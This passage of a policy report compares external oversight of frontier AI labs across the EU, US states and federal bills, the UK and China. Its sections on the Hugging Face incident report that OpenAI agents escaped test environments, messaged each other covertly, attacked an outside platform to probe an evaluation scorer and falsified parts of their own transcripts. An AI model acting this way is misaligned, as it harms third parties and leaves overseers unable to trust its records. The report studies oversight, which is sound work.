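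These companies still have to obey the Act if they offer such models in the EU. Meta could argue that its own staff had tested a model thoroughly and that Article 55 requires nothing more. The Commission could reply that outside evaluation is now part of the state of the art, since the code treats it as normal and most of Meta's competitors have accepted it. It is uncertain which side would win. Even for companies that sign, following the code isn't conclusive evidence that they have met their legal obligations, according to Samwald and colleagues.

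### The Commission's power to inspect

Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documents and other information needed to show that a lab complies, without waiting for the lab to hire anyone. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, as well as the possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

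The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model either to check the company's compliance when information requests haven't settled the matter, or to investigate systemic risks. The office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office can use its own staff, or the Commission can appoint independent experts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, makes this a strong power on paper. The Commission can demand every level of access that a lab's own employees have, and sometimes more. It can also make a lab switch off logging, which would stop Larkfield from seeing which weaknesses the testers were looking for. When it appoints experts, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had contracts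 with one in at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. Larkfield could object to an expert but couldn't veto the appointment.

Outside scientists can prompt an investigation. Under Article 90, a scientific panel can send the Commission a "qualified alert" about a model that poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. An alert gives the AI Office a reason to evaluate the model but doesn't oblige it to. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the panel began work on June 1 with 60 experts, and that a third of them together can ask the Commission to demand documents from a company. *Article 68* requires the experts to be independent of AI companies but has the Commission select them.

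Article 101 lets the Commission fine companies for violations such as having inadequate safeguards or refusing to let it test a model. The maximum for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. For a lab with €20 billion in revenue, that would be €600 million, while New York's maximum for a repeated violation is $3 million. Before the Commission imposes a fine, the company can see the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to respond.

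In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this if it finds initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission could therefore delay Larkfield's release, which officials cannot do under any of the three US state laws.

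Under Article 92, the AI Office "may" conduct evaluations but does not have to, so a lab could release models for years without one. The office is also unlikely to evaluate models often if it lacks staff, and in 2025 the chapter's drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. An Illinois audit will be much narrower than a Commission evaluation, but every large developer will have to undergo an audit each year. The code falls between the two because it makes outside evaluation routine, but only for signatories and only when no exception applies.

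| Choice | Outside evaluation under the code | Evaluation by the Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Whether outside review happens | Signatories commit to it, but first decide for themselves whether an exception applies | The AI Office decides case by case |
| Who does it | Independent evaluators that the lab chooses | Officials, or experts that the Commission appoints |
| What it covers | Each systemic risk, including the four that all signatories must consider | Compliance with the Act, or systemic risks |
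| Against what standard | State-of-the-art testing methods, but the lab's own criteria for acceptable risk | The Act's requirements |
| With what access | Adequate access, including a version with few safeguards where appropriate | Whatever the evaluation needs, up to employee level and possibly beyond |
| How often | Before release, then after material changes or at six-monthly updates, though the lab can reuse results that still apply | No schedule |
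| Who sees the result and must act on it | The AI Office sees it; the lab decides whether to release the model | The Commission sees it and can fine the lab or restrict the model |

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Labs have had these duties since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes the later date as the end of a grace period. Companies have extra time to comply for models already on the market in August 2025.

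The AI Office used its powers within the month. Its first requests for information went out on August 29, according to Mondaq, or August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies before the office, found its pre-August approach "very cooperative".

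It is less clear whether the requests were legally binding. Mondaq says they were, but Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that companies don't have to answer a "simple" request from the AI Office when it concerns AI systems rather than general-purpose models, though they risk a fine if their answer is misleading. Ignoring a request about its models would be riskier for a lab, because the Commission could treat the silence as grounds for an evaluation.

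The Commission didn't name the recipients at first. In October its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said they included OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. Over the summer an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. The AI Office wrote to both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

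Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A lab could argue that an accident during testing falls under this exclusion. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* includes models that a company uses in internal processes essential to a product or service for others, or in ways that affect people's rights in the EU. Under that reading, Larkfield might be covered if an unreleased model ran part of its customer service, but perhaps not if the same model broke into another company during an experiment, which could easily do more harm.

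Virkkunen has defended the Act by saying it covers a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The article also reports that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, and notes that a request for information doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

As far as is publicly known, by early December the Commission had not fined a frontier lab or used Article 92 to test a model. Mätzler reports that it had set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. In its newest step under the Act, on December 2, it began applying a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The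 ban doesn't add review of frontier models. For now, the August requests are the best evidence of how the office reads Article 55. The office asked labs about external evaluations, which suggests that it considers them relevant to compliance even though the article doesn't mention them.

### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom has no comparable powers, because Parliament has passed no frontier AI statute. If Larkfield declined to provide a model, the UK AI Security Institute couldn't compel or fine it. The EU safety chapter's drafters nevertheless held the institute up to the Commission as an example, because it had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by offering higher pay and hiring faster.

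China makes state review a condition of public release for many services. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithms with the authorities. The measures also require services to uphold "core socialist values," avoid content that the state prohibits, and follow rules on discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. They don't cover models that aren't offered to the public, including dangerous ones that a lab uses only internally.

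A state body can be independent of a lab and still have an interest in what its review finds. Officials in Brussels and Beijing work outside the lab and don't need its fees, so their reviews meet the basic definition of independent scrutiny. They can also insist on evidence that a hired firm could only request. But a government may want a domestic company to succeed, may use that company's models itself, or may have a political reason to obstruct a foreign company. The European Commission has to pursue both aims of the AI Act, which are to encourage the use of AI and to protect people from it.

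China's review shows that independence from the lab doesn't guarantee useful scrutiny. A chatbot may pass because officials are satisfied that it avoids forbidden political subjects, which reveals little about whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The EU's standard is much closer to the risks that the US state laws address, and outside experts can do the testing. But the Commission chooses those experts, and its July rules don't require it to publish their findings.

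## What scrutiny do labs accept by agreement, and what has it shown?

In the United States and the United Kingdom, outsiders usually examine a frontier model because its developer has agreed to let them. Government centers test models before release, research organizations work on terms they negotiate with the lab, and several labs have made wider promises to the White House and the public. Such agreements can work quickly: in August 2026, one led to a 91-page outside report on a serious incident four weeks after the lab and the investigators settled their terms. But the lab chose which dates the investigators could examine, and it could redact their report.

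### Tests by government centers

A lab can end the UK AI Security Institute's testing by withholding its next model. While the labs cooperate, the institute can compare models from several companies, which may reveal patterns that a lab's own staff would find hard to see. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) notes, for example, that agents from more than one company have improvised ways to message each other without permission. It refers to an incident report by the institute on unsanctioned behaviour during cyber testing.

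The UK institute's US counterpart is a unit of the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump, and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

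OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with CAISI since the Biden administration. In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it test models before and after release and do other research. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Labs often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. If Larkfield did this, officials could find out how much help its model would give someone making a biological weapon without its filters, and how well the filters block it.

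The agreements have two limits. The center described the changes that labs make after seeing results as voluntary, so Larkfield could read a worrying result and release the model anyway. The government can also change the terms, and the May agreements were earlier partnerships renegotiated to fit the new administration's directives.

The following month, White House officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times. They wanted the center to publish nothing while the government carried out a new executive order. The White House had already made the center take down its announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. A White House spokeswoman replied that many agencies were contributing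 to the president's AI agenda and that the administration was working closely together.

The center continued to test models with the labs' agreement, and officials could still learn from the results. But the government, not a lab, cut off outside researchers and the rest of the public from the findings. OpenAI had asked for the center to have more resources and responsibilities.

### The June executive order

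President Trump signed the order in June 2026. According to Hindustan Times, it was a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security concerns to count for more when the government evaluates models. Some officials complained that the order told a new group to do work the center was already doing. The center still plays a role in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before release, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

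It is hard to judge what the order has achieved. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that many details of the new federal process were confidential. Some of this secrecy may be justified, because a list of the cyberattacks a model can carry out would help an attacker. But the secrecy also covers ordinary facts about the review, such as what labs have agreed to hand over and what happens if officials dislike a result.

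Analysts told the Wall Street Journal that companies might have to rethink their release plans if they feared that security officials would find a model risky and slow its release. A lab that had agreed to the review could then find it difficult to withdraw. A president can also revoke an executive order without Congress, so the review could end or change sharply after an election.

### Who directs CAISSI?

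In April 2026 the White House asked the center's director, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started. Some officials thought the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the center's parent institute has also been its acting director since then.

On November 8, the Associated Press reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about the center, but said in a statement that Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science and technology advisers to report on risks, and would ensure continued US leadership.

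Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but an earlier story supports their account. On October 12, CNA relayed a report by The Information that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs its science and technology office. A White House official told The Information that, because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department, the center's leadership needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

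Critics fear that officials will alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The Associated Press gives no example of anyone changing a finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice a change while the center publishes nothing.

### The White House Accord and the embedded evaluators

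On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NDTV Profit, the companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and they committed to internal controls and outside auditors. Nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump spoke of "tremendous self-policing". By early November his administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press.

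In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, which is the accord's first clear deadline. Hiring an auditor settles only one of the seven choices, or two if the public learns who the auditor is. A signatory could keep its word by asking for either a thorough check of its safeguards or a short letter confirming that it has a safety committee.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to accept embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab with continuing access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in September, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to the news agency ANI. If Larkfield loosened its filters after the ten-day test, an embedded evaluator might notice the change the day engineers made it.

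But these pledges let the companies set the terms. The Associated Press points out that labs can limit what outside evaluators see or do without them. The pledges also make the government's role less clear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing plays if officials also encourage the largest labs to hire their own evaluators.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

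The best-documented case of scrutiny by agreement followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. OpenAI asked METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research to analyse what the agents had done (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, nine days after the company linked the attack to its agents. They worked in OpenAI's offices for six days in all and published their findings on August 26.

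#### What the investigators could ask

The agreement's seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the evaluation had contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resembled questions METR had already proposed for investigations of this kind.

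OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records that the investigators saw came from July 7 or later. These dates left out earlier unauthorized messages between agents, which OpenAI had traced back to May, and the agents' further break-ins to OpenAI's own systems between July 13 and July 19. The agreement also excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

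In July, METR had argued that outside investigators should go further and look for the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. It accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

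#### What they saw, and how they found out what was missing

The plan was for a single two-day visit. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the hidden message board that the agents had used. When the investigators asked for more, they received about 200 further transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, but the entries arrived late on the last day. Many of the entries were fragments of files, and the full set made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

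The investigators still had doubts about how complete the records were, so OpenAI invited them back on August 5. To test the records, they took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agent behind only three of those in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity.

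OpenAI then gathered about 1,200 transcripts with a simple search that the investigators could check, and invited them back a second time on August 15. Because some of these transcripts overlapped with the earlier set, the new total was about 1,300. When the investigators repeated their test with another 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and the likely source of six more. They concluded that they now had a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

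These visits changed both the findings and the level of confidence in them. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They would have missed this if OpenAI had held them to the original two days, although they had warned in their first draft that the data might be incomplete. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but it had no duty to do so, and another lab might have kept to the original plan.

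The investigators also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They couldn't run the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents in the attack, so they couldn't test how it would have behaved in slightly different circumstances. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use the model either, because the company had locked it away after the incident. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves, so they relied on OpenAI to produce each dataset they requested.

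#### What they found

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation's automated scorer worked, whereas press accounts had described an attempt to steal the answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would fail them for getting the answers in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

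In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent had made its record misstate what had happened. All the cases the investigators noticed were small tests. They also searched for agents that had tried to warn a human about what was going on, and found between three and six that briefly considered it but none that did.

This is far more than an ordinary evaluation would reveal. An outsider with only black-box access to a finished model would have learned almost nothing about the episode. Some of it also matters for oversight in general, because if agents can alter the records of what they have done, a reviewer who relies on those records needs some way to check them.

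Other important facts came from OpenAI alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that one of its teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know about it. OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face only about a week after it peaked. METR and Redwood had agreed not to assess why OpenAI's monitoring failed or whether the new safeguards are good enough, which are probably the most useful questions for preventing another attack.

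OpenAI also used external advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to help validate its key findings and identify improvements, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. The report gives OpenAI's account of the advisers' work, whereas METR and Redwood published their own conclusions.

#### What OpenAI could remove

The investigators were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other information that wasn't already public. A private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model, citing intellectual property.

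To protect themselves, Wijk and colleagues state on the first page that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. This is useful because readers can judge a redaction better if they know that it exists and what kind of information it hides. The investigators still edited the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They also admit considering whether a harsh report might deter labs from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

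#### What it cost

METR took no payment, in line with its usual policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which the investigators estimate was worth about $400,000. That comes to roughly $300 for each transcript, many of which ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). The three investigators couldn't have read that much in six days, so they had AI agents read most of it.

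Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The Next Web remarked that the inquiry's tool, subject and funding all came from one company. Free credits also raise a possible conflict of interest, though a reviewer who paid full price would still have needed OpenAI's help. Between the first visit and the last, OpenAI raised the speed at which the investigators could use the model tenfold at their request, and they would have got through much less without the increase.

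The table shows how the seven choices were divided between the company and the investigators.

| Choice | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Whether outside review happens | An investigation of one incident | OpenAI asked for it, and METR and Redwood accepted |
| Who does it | Two people from METR and one from Redwood | OpenAI chose which organizations to ask |
| What it covers | Seven questions about June 26 to July 13 | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on the questions |
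| Against what standard | None, because the task was to establish facts | Both sides left safeguards and planned fixes out of scope |
| With what access | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and interviews, but not the main model | OpenAI, which supplied much of the data after the investigators asked for more |
| How often | Once, in three visits | OpenAI, which invited the investigators back twice |
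| Who sees the result and must act on it | The public sees a redacted report, and nobody has to act | OpenAI could redact anything that was not public |

### When a lab pauses the reviews

A lab can also stop reviews that have already become routine. Anthropic decided on its own to suspend external cyber evaluations from July 23, 2026. The suspension may well have been prudent, because outside tests can themselves cause harm, and models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had broken into other organizations' systems that summer. An evaluator that learns to attack software with a powerful model needs a secure place to do it.

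The suspension still shows how easily routine testing can be interrupted. No US law required Anthropic to continue the evaluations or to ask anyone before it stopped them. If Larkfield suspended its outside tests for a month because of a real security problem and released a new model during that month, nobody could make it delay the release until the tests resumed.

### How much has agreement achieved?

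Speed is the best argument for scrutiny by agreement. METR and Redwood were inside OpenAI little more than a week after the company discovered what its agents had done. The European Commission sent its first requests for information in late August, around when the investigators published. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Commission could enforce its rules only from August 2. But an agency that uses legal powers generally has to define its request, give the company time to answer and allow for an appeal. By then, the staff who remember the incident may have moved to other jobs.

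Labs can also cooperate better when they have agreed to scrutiny. Matt O'Shaughnessy of CDT says in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that organizations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is done only to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to bring about deeper changes. OpenAI went well beyond the minimum when it gave the investigators unredacted transcripts and researchers' time during its own inquiry. A company preparing for a court case might have sent everything through its lawyers.

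Critics of scrutiny by agreement mostly object to what it leaves unexamined. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected that the team was too small and the scope far too narrow. Another wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", since OpenAI could edit the text and decline to invite the same people next time. A third thought the report had real limits but was much better than one from the company alone.

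The third reader seems closest to the truth. The investigators reported facts that embarrassed OpenAI, corrected a common misunderstanding of the attack and explained in detail what they hadn't been able to see, which suggests they weren't writing to please the company. But however candid they were, they couldn't answer questions that OpenAI kept off the list. The *Fortune* reporter Forlini noticed that even OpenAI's own report left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues could describe the instructions because one of the seven questions was about them.

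Evaluators may hold back criticism to protect their access to a lab. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that some evaluators have told her they need to be cautious if they want a lab to invite them back. Labs can also avoid outside review. If Larkfield's agents attacked a hospital, Larkfield could invite METR, choose a gentler firm or investigate the attack alone. A lab with more to hide has more reason to avoid METR, so the published investigations may give too favourable a picture of the industry.

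Better contracts could remove some of these weaknesses. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators have urged labs, in a joint letter, to use evaluators who keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. They also want labs to admit several evaluation groups and give each the same access as the labs' own safety staff. On those terms, METR and Redwood could have decided what to publish, and a second team could have checked their reading of the transcripts. Labs could accept these terms without a new law, but could also drop them from the next contract.

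## Whom would the proposed mandates cover, and what would they add?

Labs can later refuse outside review that they accepted by agreement, but two American proposals would make review mandatory for the largest labs. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require yearly compliance audits and, for the very largest developers, continuing adequacy assessments. California officials have recommended that the state write its own safety standards and require labs to show independent reviewers that they meet them. Neither proposal is law, and the federal bill could block part of California's plan.

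### Which labs the FRONTIER Act would cover

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft law on AI. As many as eight House committees would have had to consider it, so its authors split it into smaller bills (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Obernolte introduced the bill on catastrophic risk on July 23. Trahan was one of its five original cosponsors (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

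The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or have started to. Their duties depend on their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months:

- Every frontier developer would have to publish a transparency report with each new model and tell officials about critical safety incidents.
- A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, would also have to publish a frontier AI framework and hire an outsider each year to audit its compliance with that framework.
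- A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, would have to do all of this and also hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO would continually assess whether the lab's framework and safeguards were good enough.

A company has to pass both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a group. Suppose three companies have each trained a frontier model and have these totals for the past 36 months.

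| Company | Revenue | AI spending | Yearly compliance audit | Continuing IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | $20 billion | $30 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Brackwater | $2 billion | $4 billion | Yes | No |
| Tessel | $30 million | $5 billion | No | No |

Tessel spends more on AI than Brackwater but avoids both kinds of review because its revenue is $20 million too low. A company with patient investors could easily be in this position if it trained models for years before selling much. Tessel would still have to publish a transparency report when it released a model. But that report only has to cover risk assessments made under a framework, and Tessel isn't required to have one, so it might have nothing to report about catastrophic risk.

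The revenue test is presumably meant to protect startups from the cost of an audit. The spending test already does that, because no small startup spends $1 billion on AI in three years, and a company that can afford Tessel's computers can also pay an auditor. Dropping the revenue test for the audit would close the gap.

The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If better methods let a lab train a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

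Affiliates' revenue counts, so Tessel might qualify as a large developer if it belonged to a bigger group. But the bill defines affiliates as companies linked "through an intermediary". Read literally, that definition excludes a parent company that owns Tessel directly, which looks like a drafting mistake.

Even with these gaps, the federal audit would reach some labs that Illinois exempts. The Illinois law applies only above $500 million in yearly revenue, while the federal bill's threshold of $50 million over three years averages about $17 million a year. A lab that earned $100 million a year and spent $1 billion on AI over three years would need an auditor under the federal bill but not under the Illinois law.

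### What the two reviews would add

The federal compliance audit would closely follow the Illinois one, and the lab would again choose its own auditor. Under the federal version, auditors would have access to staff and systems as well as documents, but they would check only compliance with the framework. Illinois auditors must also check the lab's transparency reports and other duties.

For Brackwater, the bill would mostly extend the Illinois audit to the rest of the country. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so Brackwater couldn't publish an empty one. But its auditor wouldn't have to judge whether the framework was strong enough.

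Larkfield's IVO would have to judge whether the lab's framework, management, monitoring and safeguards reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The bill defines that level by weighing a model's expected benefits against its risks. The IVO could conclude, for instance, that the 95 percent mark for Larkfield's filters was too low. No US state requires such a review.

The assessment would also continue after the first report. The IVO would choose how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months. If it found that an earlier favourable conclusion no longer held, it would have seven days to send officials and the lab a supplemental report. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident. If Larkfield loosened its filters two months after a release, the IVO could report the change within days of concluding that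 it mattered, whereas an Illinois auditor might not look at it until the following year.

#### Models that a lab uses internally

The bill applies every duty in the IVO system to catastrophic risk from internal use as well as from public release. Suppose Larkfield trains a model and uses it only internally for five months, running thousands of copies to write code for the next model. Larkfield would not publish a transparency report, since it hasn't released the model. But its IVO would have to consider whether the copies could escape Larkfield's control or attack another company.

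Brackwater's use of the same model would receive less scrutiny. Its framework would have to explain how it decides whether to use a model internally, and its auditor could check whether it had followed that process. Like labs under the state laws, Brackwater would send officials regular summaries of its own assessments of internal use. Tessel would have neither duty, even if it used all its models only internally.

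#### Incidents without injuries

The bill would also bring many more incidents to officials' attention. Any loss of control of a frontier model would count as a critical safety incident, even if nobody was hurt, and so would any theft of model weights. If Larkfield's model escaped and wrecked another company's servers, Larkfield might not have to report it under the state laws, but under the bill it would have 72 hours to tell federal officials. Tessel would have to report such an incident too, because this duty has no revenue test.

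### When the federal duties would start

Most of the duties would begin long after the president signed the bill. Suppose that it became law on March 1, 2027.

| Date | What would happen |
|---|---|
| March 1, 2027 | Transparency reports become compulsory for new models, and the limits on state laws take effect |
| August 28, 2027 | Deadline for the Commerce Department to write rules on frameworks and IVO licences, and to set up a system for incident reports |
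| March 1, 2028 | Deadline for large developers to publish frameworks and hire compliance auditors |
| One year after the department licenses the first IVO able to take on a client | Deadline for very large developers to hire an IVO |

The last duty has no fixed date because the bill sets no deadline for the first licence. If the department licensed an IVO on December 1, 2027, Larkfield would have until December 1, 2028 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until mid-2029. If no applicant qualified, the duty would never begin.

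Waiting makes some sense, since a lab can't hire a licensed reviewer that doesn't exist. But the deadline for every very large developer runs from the first licence, even if that IVO has room for only one client. The others might then have to hire it anyway, find another IVO or break the law. The bill would require the federal Government Accountability Office to report each year on the number of IVOs and whether they could meet demand, but includes no procedure for a shortage.

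### What California's report recommends

California's plan began with an executive order that Governor Gavin Newsom issued on September 18, 2026, after that summer's cyberattacks by AI agents. He asked state agencies to recommend, among other things, how to require external evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of the companies' frameworks. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that some of these ideas were in SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024.

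The Government Operations Agency wrote the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, after consulting the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News article relaying the Anadolu news agency, dates the report to November 16; Newsom released it two days later. The report's recommendations aren't legally binding, and most would need legislation.

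SB 53 requires labs to follow frameworks that they largely design themselves. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a system in which the state would instead set baseline standards and companies would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Licensed independent verification organizations (IVOs) would turn the standards into test procedures, assess the labs continually and send their unredacted findings to regulators.

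Review during training could make a large difference to Larkfield. If a model became able to help with biological weapons halfway through training, the IVO might ask Larkfield to improve its security before the model became any more capable. A reviewer who first saw the model three weeks before release would be too late to ask for this. The federal bill's IVO could also look at training, because it must consider risks from a lab's development of models. California's version would tie the review to standards that apply during training.

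California's coverage is less certain. Newsom's office refers to standards for "all AI companies", but UA.News says they would apply only to major developers of advanced models. If the legislature kept SB 53's threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue, Tessel would be exempt from both California's mandate and the federal one. Brackwater, which averages about $667 million a year, would probably be covered.

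The report would also extend oversight beyond the reviews. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists proposals to shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and to protect whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees, a protection that legislators cut from SB 53. California would also be able to order a dangerous model to be shut down in an emergency.

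Another recommendation concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Labs would tell the state how much of their computing power they devote to automated AI research, and the state could cap that amount if the danger became too great. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, considers this the most important part of the plan. In *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, he warns that legislators would have to define AI research carefully, or labs could avoid the cap by calling the work something else.

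The table compares California's plan with the two reviews in the FRONTIER Act.

| Choice | FRONTIER Act audit | FRONTIER Act assessment | California's recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether outside review happens | Compulsory for large and very large developers | Compulsory for very large developers | Compulsory, with the exact threshold for legislators to set |
| Who does it | A competent firm that the lab chooses | A federally licensed IVO that the lab chooses | A state-licensed IVO, which the state might assign |
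| What it covers | Compliance with the lab's framework | Whether safeguards against catastrophic risk are adequate, including in internal use | Safety and security from training to deployment |
| Against what standard | The lab's framework, which must meet federal minimums | An acceptable level of catastrophic risk | Baseline standards that the state sets |
| With what access | Records, staff and systems, as necessary | Records, staff and systems, as necessary | Enough access to the models, staff and information |
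| How often | Every year | Continually, with reports at least every six months | Continually |
| Who sees the result and must act on it | The public and officials see a redacted report; the lab can ignore its advice | Officials see the full report, and the lab must respond to its recommendations | Regulators see unredacted findings and can intervene |

### What California has done since the report

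In September, as a candidate for governor, Xavier Becerra wouldn't commit to Newsom's guidelines, and neither would his Republican opponent, according to CalMatters' *Neither Becerra nor Hilton will commit to AI safety guidelines* (2026). But in November, after winning the election, Becerra promised to move quickly with legislators to enact "robust standards, independent verification, full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Wiblin pointed out that this list leaves out the cap on automated AI research.

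On November 23, Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. He expected it to take five or six months longer if legislators left the matter to the next governor, KALW's *Newsom lays out some goals for last six weeks in office* (2026) reports.

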